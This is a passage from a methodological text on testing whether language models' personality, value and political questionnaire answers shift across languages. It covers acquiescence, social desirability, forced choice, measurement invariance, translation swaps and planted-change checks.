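Misread negations could produce the same pattern as response bias. If a model overlooks the "not" in "I do not enjoy parties", it treats a reverse-keyed item as a forward-keyed one. The mean of the reverse-keyed items then rises with the trait instead of falling, so it correlates positively with the forward-keyed mean even if the model has no response bias. Meyer and colleagues checked for this by leaving out all reverse-keyed items that contained a negation. The correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, so misread negations are an unlikely explanation for their results. A translated questionnaire needs its own check, because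 a reverse-keyed item without a negation in English may need one in another language.

Even if trait and bias are not independent, the sign of the correlation between forward and reverse means still shows which has the larger variance. If trait and bias have a covariance c, the covariance between forward and reverse means is still σ_b² − σ_t², because the two terms containing c cancel. Only the size of the correlation changes, since the forward means now vary more or less than the reverse means. With a bias variance of 0.3, a trait variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5 between trait and bias, the formula gives a bias share of 78% instead of the correct 75%. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the variances of the forward and reverse means, which should be about equal if trait and bias are independent and both kinds of item are equally sensitive to the trait.

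### Adding an agreement factor

The estimates so far treat every item as an equally good measure of the trait. A factor model can estimate the loadings and separate out agreement at the same time. Aichholzer (2015), in *Controlling acquiescence bias in measurement invariance tests*, does this by adding one term to the equation for each answer:

x = τ + λη + δ + ε

Here δ is the respondent's readiness to agree, which can be positive or negative. Its loading is 1 on every item, so the analyst has to keep the original scores on reverse-keyed items and let their trait loadings be negative. The model assumes that δ is uncorrelated with the trait.

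If ω (omega) is the variance of the agreement factor, the covariance between two items is

λ₁λ₂ψ + ω

Suppose the trait variance ψ is 0.36, the agreement variance ω is 0.04, and all loadings are 1 or −1. Two items keyed in the same direction have a covariance of 0.40, and two items keyed in opposite directions have a covariance of −0.32. Half the difference between these covariances equals ψ, and half their sum equals ω. If every item is forward-keyed, every covariance is 0.40, and the analyst can't tell how much of it comes from the trait and how much from agreement.

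The invariance steps for a 12-item scale in English and Chinese are then as follows.

| Model | What the analyst does with the agreement factor | Degrees of freedom | Without the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Estimates its variance in each language and fixes its mean at 0 | 106 | 108 |
| Metric | Keeps its loadings at 1 while making the trait loadings equal | 117 | 119 |
| Scalar | Estimates its Chinese mean as well as the Chinese trait mean | 127 | 130 |

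The relevant comparison is between the Chinese trait means from the two scalar models. Suppose the trait is the same in both languages but every raw answer is 0.2 higher in Chinese. If the loadings are 1 or −1 and the residual variances are equal, the estimated trait differences are roughly as follows.

| Items | Without the agreement factor | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 forward, 6 reverse | 0 | 0 |
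| 8 forward, 4 reverse | 0.07 | 0 |
| 12 forward | 0.2 | No unique estimate |

An analyst can test whether a latent difference reflects a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content by adding a factor for that tendency to the measurement model. Agreement is the better explanation if the difference largely disappears, but is probably not responsible if the difference barely changes.

The simulation study supports this method for scales in which at least a third of the items are reverse-keyed. Ignoring a strong tendency to agree made even the configural model fit badly, which may be one reason human factor models fit language models' answers poorly. Adding the agreement factor restored a good fit at every step and brought the latent means close to their true values. For scales with only forward-keyed items, the model often failed to converge or produced negative variances, and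 the latent means were still wrong when it did converge. The simulated groups differed only in their tendency to agree, whereas real questionnaires also have translation errors, so their results will rarely be as clean.

Groups can pass an invariance test even if some agree with items more readily than others. Aichholzer compared three education groups in large German and American surveys, using ten-item Big Five questionnaires with one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item per trait. In the American survey, a factor for the tendency to agree explained 14.2% of the variance in answers among the least educated and 3.9% among the most educated. Adding this factor raised the CFI of the configural model from 0.960 to 0.997 but hardly changed the conclusions about invariance. The agreement factor is therefore worth fitting even when the ordinary scalar model passes.

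When the same personas answer in both languages, the paired model needs one agreement factor per language. These factors should be free to correlate, since a persona that the language model plays as compliant may agree more readily in both languages.

The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, but its circle of opposing values partly makes up for this. A general tendency to give high ratings raises the ratings of all values, whereas a change in priorities raises some and lowers those of the opposing values. The general factor suggested earlier for value ratings can separate the two. It can't distinguish a tendency to give high ratings from a real increase in the importance of every value, and it can't be used when only the benevolence items were given.

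Another option for a one-directional scale is to measure the tendency to agree with a set of extra statements on unrelated subjects. This makes the questionnaire much longer. It also assumes that the tendency carries over from the extra statements to the scale, which is uncertain for language models. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most stable within a single questionnaire and less stable across different kinds of instrument.

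### Why balanced keying does not remove socially desirable answers

A model that gives more socially desirable answers in one language agrees more that it "is helpful and unselfish with others" and less that it "tends to find fault with others". If s is the size of this effect on each answer, the forward and reverse means become

F = m + t + s + b

R = m − t − s + b

Half the difference is now t + s, the trait shift plus the desirability shift. The agreement factor can't separate the two, because it captures only what moves both kinds of item in the same direction. A desirability shift of 0.3 between languages is therefore indistinguishable from a trait shift of 0.3, even on a perfectly balanced scale. For the same reason, Meyer and colleagues count social desirability as part of the trait.

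In the batch-size experiments described earlier, GPT-4's scores moved in the desirable direction by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. When Salecha and colleagues used only positively keyed items, the average shift was 0.76 points on the five-point scale. With only reversed items, it was 0.37 points. If GPT-4 had only become readier to agree, the two versions would have shifted the scores in opposite directions. The average of the two shifts, about 0.57 points, is a rough estimate of the part of the shift that a greater readiness to agree can't explain.

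Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, ran a more direct test on nine models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and answered 60 statements twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On a seven-point scale, the answers of all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were significant at the 1% level. The shifts were similar in size to those in people given such instructions.

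This shows that current models can produce a desirable profile when told to, but not that they do so unprompted or more in one language than another. Agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness rose while neuroticism fell, so a difference between languages with the same pattern across all five traits should make a researcher suspect a change in response style. The Chinese scores that Shao and colleagues reported don't quite fit this pattern, because extraversion moved in the desirable direction while agreeableness, emotional stability and openness moved the other way.

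### Desirability ratings and neutral wording

Ratings of how desirable each statement is can help separate a trait shift from a tendency to give more desirable answers. Okada and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate statements from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable), 30 times each. Of two statements that measure extraversion, "Make friends easily" scored 8.07 and "Don't talk a lot" scored 4.98, almost exactly neutral. If a model portrays characters as more extraverted in Chinese, agreement with the first statement should rise and agreement with the second should fall. If it only gives more desirable answers, agreement with the first should still rise, but agreement with the second should hardly change.

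Researchers can also use ratings of questionnaire items to test whether desirability explains differences between models. Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology interns rate 300 items on several properties. Desirability was the property most strongly associated with how an item related to the main component of differences between models. Its standardised coefficient was −0.41, compared with 0.23 for content about inner life.

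This approach needs items whose desirability and keying aren't correlated, and some traits have very few. Of the twelve agreeableness statements that Okada and colleagues selected, the closest to neutral was "Am easy to satisfy", at 6.63. Nearly all the others were clearly flattering or unflattering, so ratings can do little to separate agreeableness from a tendency to choose flattering answers.

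The ratings may also differ between languages. The two models' ratings of 100 English adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, which is reassuring for English. Okada and colleagues recommend new ratings for each language and culture. Researchers should check at least some of these against native speakers' judgements, because the ratings may otherwise reflect only the models that produced them.

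Researchers can also address the problem before the model answers, by rewriting items in more neutral language. "Tends to find fault with others" could become "points out mistakes when noticing them", which is less obviously bad. Salecha and colleagues suspect that models may show less bias on less evaluative questionnaires. They cite a less evaluative Big Five measure that Wood, Anglim and Horwood published for people in 2022, but they did not test it on models. A rewritten item may also measure something slightly different, since pointing out mistakes can be kind. The researcher then has to repeat the factor analysis and can no longer compare results with those from the original questionnaire.

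### Forced choice

A forced-choice questionnaire asks which of two statements describes the respondent better. Okada and colleagues paired statements that were about different traits but nearly equal in desirability. For example, they paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00 for desirability. The two statements in a pair differed by 0.03 points on average and by at most 0.18.

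Suppose that the appeal of a statement is the sum of its relation to the trait, λη, a general readiness to agree, b, and the pull of desirability, sd, where d is the statement's desirability. The choice between statements 1 and 2 then depends on

(λ₂η₂ − λ₁η₁) + s(d₂ − d₁)

When respondents compare two statements, a tendency to agree cancels out because it adds the same amount to both, and a tendency to give desirable answers nearly cancels out if the statements are matched on desirability. In the experiment, respondents marked their preference between the two statements on a seven-point scale, and only four of the 45 shifts between the honest and best-impression instructions remained significant.

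The forced-choice scores followed the personas' intended profiles less closely than ordinary ratings did, although most of the correlations were at least 0.50. This may be partly because the 60 statements gave 60 ratings but only 30 choices. Having fewer answers also makes the reduction in bias look somewhat larger than it is. Okada and colleagues divided the average shift by its standard deviation across personas, so noisier scores produce smaller effects even when the average shift is the same.

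Scoring is also harder. If a researcher awards one point per pair to the trait of the chosen statement, 30 pairs always give a total of 30 points. The five trait scores then average 6 for every persona in every language, so a score can't rise on one trait without falling on at least one other. Okada and colleagues avoided this with Thurstonian item response theory, which models each choice as a difference between two latent preferences, as in the expression above. The method requires specialised software and enough personas to estimate the parameters of every pair.

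Even with this scoring, matched pairs can miss a real change. The two statements in a pair are about equally desirable, so each pair compares the desirable sides of two traits or the undesirable sides. If a model portrayed people as more agreeable, diligent and calm in Chinese, all by the same amount, the appeal of both statements would shift about equally and the choices would hardly change. Forced choice is therefore much better at detecting a change in one trait relative to the others than an improvement in all of them together.

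Translation can also make matched statements unequally desirable. If, in Chinese, respecting others is more desirable than staying calm, the pair favours agreeableness in that language, and the bias the format was meant to remove returns as a difference between languages. The researcher has to match the pairs on ratings from both languages, which leaves fewer statements to choose from. The researcher also has to swap the left and right statements in half the requests, because a preference for one position doesn't cancel as a tendency to agree does.

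## Experiments that isolate the source of a shift

An invariance test can identify which item changed between two languages, but not why. The translator may have chosen a milder phrase, the persona's description may have a different effect in Chinese, or the answer labels may differ in strength. To narrow down the cause, the researcher can ask the same model again with one part of the prompt changed. People would remember the first round of questions, but a model that receives each request separately has no record of its earlier answers.

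| Experiment | What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation swap | The translation of the items | The language | Established |
| Language cross | The language of the items or of the persona, one at a time | The content of both | Established, with fewer examples |
| Format baseline | Wording, option order or answer format | The language and the intended meaning | Established |
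| Planted change | The trait or an item, in a known direction | Everything else | Proposed check |

### Swapping the translation

If a model answers two Spanish translations of a questionnaire differently, the language can't be the cause. Comparing the model's answers to each translation with its answers to the English original shows how much the shift between languages depends on the translator's choices.

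Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran this experiment with the Political Compass. Of its 62 statements, 18 count towards an economic axis, where lower scores are further left, and 43 towards a social axis, where lower scores are more libertarian. Five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, answered the official English, Spanish and French versions four times. They then repeated the Spanish and French tests with new translations from DeepL, a machine translation service. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 new translations differed from the official wording.

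The overall pattern held when the DeepL versions replaced the official ones. With the official versions, 13 of the 30 shifts between languages were clearly different from zero when the researchers resampled the statements. Twelve of these kept their sign and remained clearly different from zero with the DeepL versions. However, some individual estimates changed a lot.

| Shift on the economic axis | Official translation | DeepL translation |
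|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, French minus English | 4.781 | 5.625 |
| Mistral Large, Spanish minus English | −1.719 | −1.188 |
| GPT-4o, French minus English | −0.938 | −1.917 |
| Qwen-2.5, Spanish minus French | −0.312 | 1.062 |

Before looking at any answers, the researchers also checked the official Spanish version for changes in meaning and flagged ten statements. Leaving these out did not change the sign of any clear shift between Spanish and English. Translation faults therefore probably do not explain the whole pattern, though they may explain part of it.

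A shift can survive a translation swap even if the trait didn't change. Replacing only the statements doesn't fix faults in the Spanish instructions or answer labels. Two translators may also face the same problem if Spanish has no close equivalent for an English phrase. To support a claim that the models' politics differ between languages, the study would need several hundred varied respondents instead of five models, and a factor model of each axis with equal loadings and intercepts across languages.

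A swap would also help with *AIPsychoBench*, where optimism scores were 5.8% lower in German than in English. The benchmark used one machine translation per language, so the German wording alone could account for the difference. The same is true of the Chinese profiles that Shao and colleagues reported.

The kind of translation also affects models' answers. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on questions with right answers, asking each question in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. The table gives the models' average accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and on Belebele, which tests reading comprehension.

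| | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |

When a language model translated XNLI, more than half of the gap with English disappeared. A likely reason is that its translations stay closer to the English source. A personality questionnaire translated this way might also produce answers closer to the English ones than a more natural translation would. A translation swap should therefore include at least one human translation.

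### Why similar answers do not mean equal intercepts

For nearly every model, the average answers to the 62 statements correlated between 0.93 and 0.97 across the official and DeepL versions. GPT-3.5 in French was the main exception, at 0.83. The models therefore tended to agree with the same statements in both versions, but the correlations do not measure whether they agreed equally strongly.

Adding 0.3 to every answer leaves the correlation at exactly 1, although every intercept may have risen by 0.3. Even apart from such a general rise, a high correlation leaves room for changes in single items. If the item means have standard deviation s in both versions and correlate at r, the standard deviation of the item-by-item changes is

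s√(2(1 − r))

With s = 1 and r = 0.95, this is 0.32, which is a large change for an intercept on a four-point scale.

The same study contains a real example, in which the researchers reworded the English questionnaire by having DeepL translate it into German and back. Four of the five models moved to the right on the economic axis, by between 0.906 and 2.469 points, even though answers to the original and reworded statements correlated at 0.92 overall. Small changes can add up to a shift of this size because the economic score is the sum of 18 item contributions divided by 8, plus a constant. If each contribution rises by only 0.5, the score rises by 18 × 0.5 / 8, or about 1.1. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so something other than the wording may have contributed to the shift.

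These correlations also run across statements within one model, whereas estimating loadings and intercepts requires many respondents.

### Crossing the language of the items with the language of the persona

When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared Lithuanian with English, they translated the employee profiles, answer labels and items together. The profiles had the same content in both languages, so differences between employees can't explain the result, but any of the three translated parts could. A crossed design separates some of these parts by also giving the model English profiles with Lithuanian items and Lithuanian profiles with English items.

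*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) used such a design on JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each answer option and never generates text. It answered the Values Survey Module 2013, a 24-item questionnaire that comes from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures. JEV answered in English and Arabic, as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas with matching ages and genders, and also without a persona. Eight request formats and 30 repetitions of each prompt brought the total to 288,000 answers.

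Repeatability was 0.997, where 1 means repeated answers are identical. The 30 repetitions therefore added almost no information, so Asseri and Asseri are right to treat the 12 matched pairs of personas as their sample.

They scored each persona on Hofstede's six dimensions and subtracted the American scores from the Saudi ones. They then measured how far this difference went in the direction of the published difference between the two countries, where 100% means equally far. In the main format, the result was 87% in English and 62% in Arabic. The crossed design used a different format, which gave higher values.

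| | Persona text in English | Persona text in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Items in English | 103.5% | 97.2% |
| Items in Arabic | 71.6% | 70.2% |

Changing the items from English to Arabic reduced the Saudi-American difference by 29.5 percentage points on average. Changing the persona text to Arabic reduced it by only 3.9 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The smaller difference in Arabic therefore came mainly from the items. However, the answer labels changed language with the items, and the general instructions changed with the persona text. Varying the language of the labels separately would show whether the statements themselves were responsible.

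### Why a smaller gap may come from weaker items

If an item's intercept is the same for Saudis and Americans, the gap between their average answers is the item's loading multiplied by the latent gap. A smaller gap between the average answers in Arabic could therefore mean that JEV portrays the two nationalities as more alike in Arabic, or that the item's loading is smaller in Arabic.

| | Latent gap | Loading | Gap in the answers |
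|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Arabic, with weaker items | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Arabic, with a smaller latent gap | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

A test of metric invariance can't detect weaker items if all the loadings have fallen in the same proportion.

Differences between personas of the same nationality can help show why the national gap narrowed. Weaker items shrink these differences and the national gap by the same proportion, so the gap divided by the standard deviation within each nationality stays the same. If only the national gap has narrowed, this ratio falls. However, the model could also portray all its personas as less distinct in Arabic, and this comparison can't distinguish that from weaker items.

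JEV's answers to individual items suggest that some items did change. The table shows the Saudi personas' answers minus the American personas' answers in the main format. Negative values mean that the Saudi personas found something more important, felt prouder or agreed more.

| Item | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| A job that family and friends respect | −1.13 | −1.03 |
| Pride in one's country | −0.77 | −0.84 |
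| Being consulted by one's boss | 0.20 | −0.34 |
| Avoiding having two bosses | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Never breaking an organisation's rules | −0.54 | −0.06 |

If loadings are equal, a smaller latent gap would shrink the gaps on all items of a dimension by the same proportion. On uncertainty avoidance, the Saudi-American gap fell from 15.5 points in English to 5.2 in Arabic. The scoring formula multiplies the item about rules by 25, so the change in that item alone reduces the gap by 12 points, more than the whole drop. The gap on another item in the dimension, about managers who lack precise answers, hardly changed (0.29 in English and 0.24 in Arabic). The Arabic wording of the rules item is therefore a more plausible cause than a general change in how JEV portrays Saudis.

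Asseri and Asseri used only one Arabic translation, so they can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of that translation's wording. Showing that the latent gap is smaller in Arabic would require a second translation and several hundred varied personas of each nationality. It would probably also require a different questionnaire, because Hofstede designed his dimensions to compare countries, and their items need not form factors when the respondents are individual personas.

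### Gender differences that vary with language

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, found similar variation in a different contrast. They asked six models to rate a newly hired candidate on the 100 items of the HEXACO inventory, telling them only the candidate's sex. Each model rated 400 men and 400 women in each of four languages. The table shows the gender difference in emotionality as Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the average standard deviation), with positive values meaning higher ratings for women.

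| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Korean increased the difference for Claude but nearly halved it for GPT-5.2. Both models answered the same official Korean translation, so a translation fault that affected them equally can't explain why the difference changed in opposite directions.

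Part of the variation in d may come from its unit, the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same prompt. If the standard deviation of Claude's answers were 27% smaller in Korean than in English, d would rise from 1.49 to 2.04 with no change in the average ratings. Choi and colleagues tried other ways of calculating the effect size, but reporting the average ratings and their spread separately for each language would be clearer.

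They also ranked the 16 emotionality items by the size of the gender difference and compared the rankings between languages. If the items work the same way in two languages, the rankings should match apart from noise. For Claude, the rank correlation was 0.827 between English and Japanese but only 0.255 between English and Korean. The average over all models and language pairs was 0.436. Low correlations are weak evidence of a change in the items for HyperCLOVA X, because its gender differences were close to zero and noise could easily reorder them. Claude's differences were large, so its low correlation between English and Korean is more likely to reflect such a change. One possible cause is that the Korean version of an item about fear of travelling in bad weather refers specifically to flying.

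Concluding that Claude portrays women as more emotional in Korean than in English would require candidates who also differ in age, work and history, so that a factor model has real differences to describe. It would also require a second Korean translation. The models rated all 100 items in one request, so sending the items separately would remove another source of correlation.

### Rewording and reformatting within one language

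A shift between languages is hard to interpret unless we know how much the answers change for trivial reasons. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion questions in English. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the full text of the answer instead of its number. These format changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation of people's average answers across 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on the four-point answer scale. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may answer more consistently.

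Removing the neutral option can create a difference. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save the life of a person from one country or from another, for every pair of 11 countries. It chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale, but favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint. The HEXACO audit used six options without a midpoint, so repeating it with five options would show whether some of the gender differences depend on forcing a choice.

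The reworded Political Compass is a baseline of the same kind. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 scored 2.125 points further right in Spanish than in English on the economic axis. When the researchers reworded both versions, the difference was −0.031. Its shift to the right in French fell from 4.781 to 2.594 but remained clear. The other four models all scored clearly further left in Spanish than in English with the new wording, but only Mistral Large had done so with the official wording. A claim about a shift in GPT-3.5's French answers is therefore much safer than one about any of these models in Spanish.

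JEV passes this check better. Across the eight request formats, the Saudi-American difference was 87% to 107% of the published one with English items and 42% to 72% with Arabic items. It was smaller with Arabic items in every format, by 25 to 47 percentage points.

The researcher can build the baseline into the estimate by writing several equivalent versions of the questionnaire in each language. If the latent means of the versions within a language have standard deviation v, and each language has k versions, the standard error that wording adds to the difference between languages is

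√(2v² / k)

With v = 0.15 and one version per language, the standard error of the latent difference is 0.21, so a difference of 0.3 is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. With five versions per language, the standard error drops to 0.09, and the same difference is about 3.2 standard errors from zero. The versions within each language must also pass the scalar test, or their latent means are not comparable.

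Khan and colleagues used only English and fitted no factor model, so their experiments can't support a claim about latent traits in different languages. Such a claim would first require repeating their formats in a second language, with enough varied personas to test the loadings and intercepts.

### Planting a known change

All the experiments so far examine shifts whose cause is unknown. To find out whether the invariance test can identify a cause, the researcher can create a shift deliberately. This check is a proposal, but parts of it have been done before. Okada and colleagues, for example, gave models personas with known Big Five profiles and measured how closely the scores followed those profiles.

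Starting with one language is best because it rules out translation effects. The researcher collects answers from one set of personas, then from a comparable set after making one of the following changes.

| Planted change | Result the researcher should expect |
|---|---|
| None | The test passes and the latent difference is close to zero |
| The personas' histories become slightly kinder | The test passes and mean agreeableness rises |
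| "Helpful and unselfish" becomes "helpful" | The test flags that item and, with the other items as anchors, the latent difference is close to zero |
| "Agree" becomes "partly agree" for every item | With only forward-keyed items, the test passes but wrongly indicates a change in the trait |

The first row measures false alarms. In 200 comparisons with no planted change, about ten should fail at the 5% level. If 40 fail, the test is too sensitive for these data, perhaps because many of the personas are nearly identical. The last row confirms a known weakness and shows how much an agreement factor and reverse-keyed items help.

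Researchers should plant mistranslations of several sizes. In the earlier search for the changed item in case B, a change of 0.8 in one intercept raised chi-square by about 100. With the same number of respondents, a change of 0.2 raises it by only about 7, so a search with a cut-off of 6.2, which allows for testing four items, would find that change only about 60% of the time. A passed test therefore doesn't rule out a change of 0.2 in an item.

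Accidental mistranslations give some idea of which faults to plant. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) used 19 physics questions that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 had always answered correctly in English. After translation into 53 languages, 18 of 1,007 answers were wrong. Some of the errors came from small changes to the answer options that introduced a contradiction or a misleading hint. These faults were easy to notice because the questions had right answers, whereas a personality item with the same kind of fault would only receive a different score.

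It is harder to introduce a trait difference deliberately than a mistranslation. Because models tend to copy stated traits, a prompt that describes a persona as kind may raise answers to items about kindness much more than answers to other agreeableness items, and the test may then correctly reject invariance. Describing life events that imply kindness should raise answers more evenly across the items. The changes should also be mild, since a very kind persona will get the top answer on every item, leaving no variation to measure.

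A planted trait could also help with the ambiguity in the JEV results. Suppose the same English description raises the answers by 0.5 with English items and by 0.3 with Arabic ones. If the description changes the trait equally in both cases, the Arabic items are only 0.6 times as sensitive, and the researcher can correct for this. The same calculation for JEV's national difference divides 71.6% by 103.5%, both obtained with English persona text, and gives a sensitivity of about 0.69. The assumption of equal change is strong, because reading Arabic items could itself change how a model portrays the character. Measuring the planted trait another way, such as by having people rate the persona's behaviour in a short story, would help to test this assumption.
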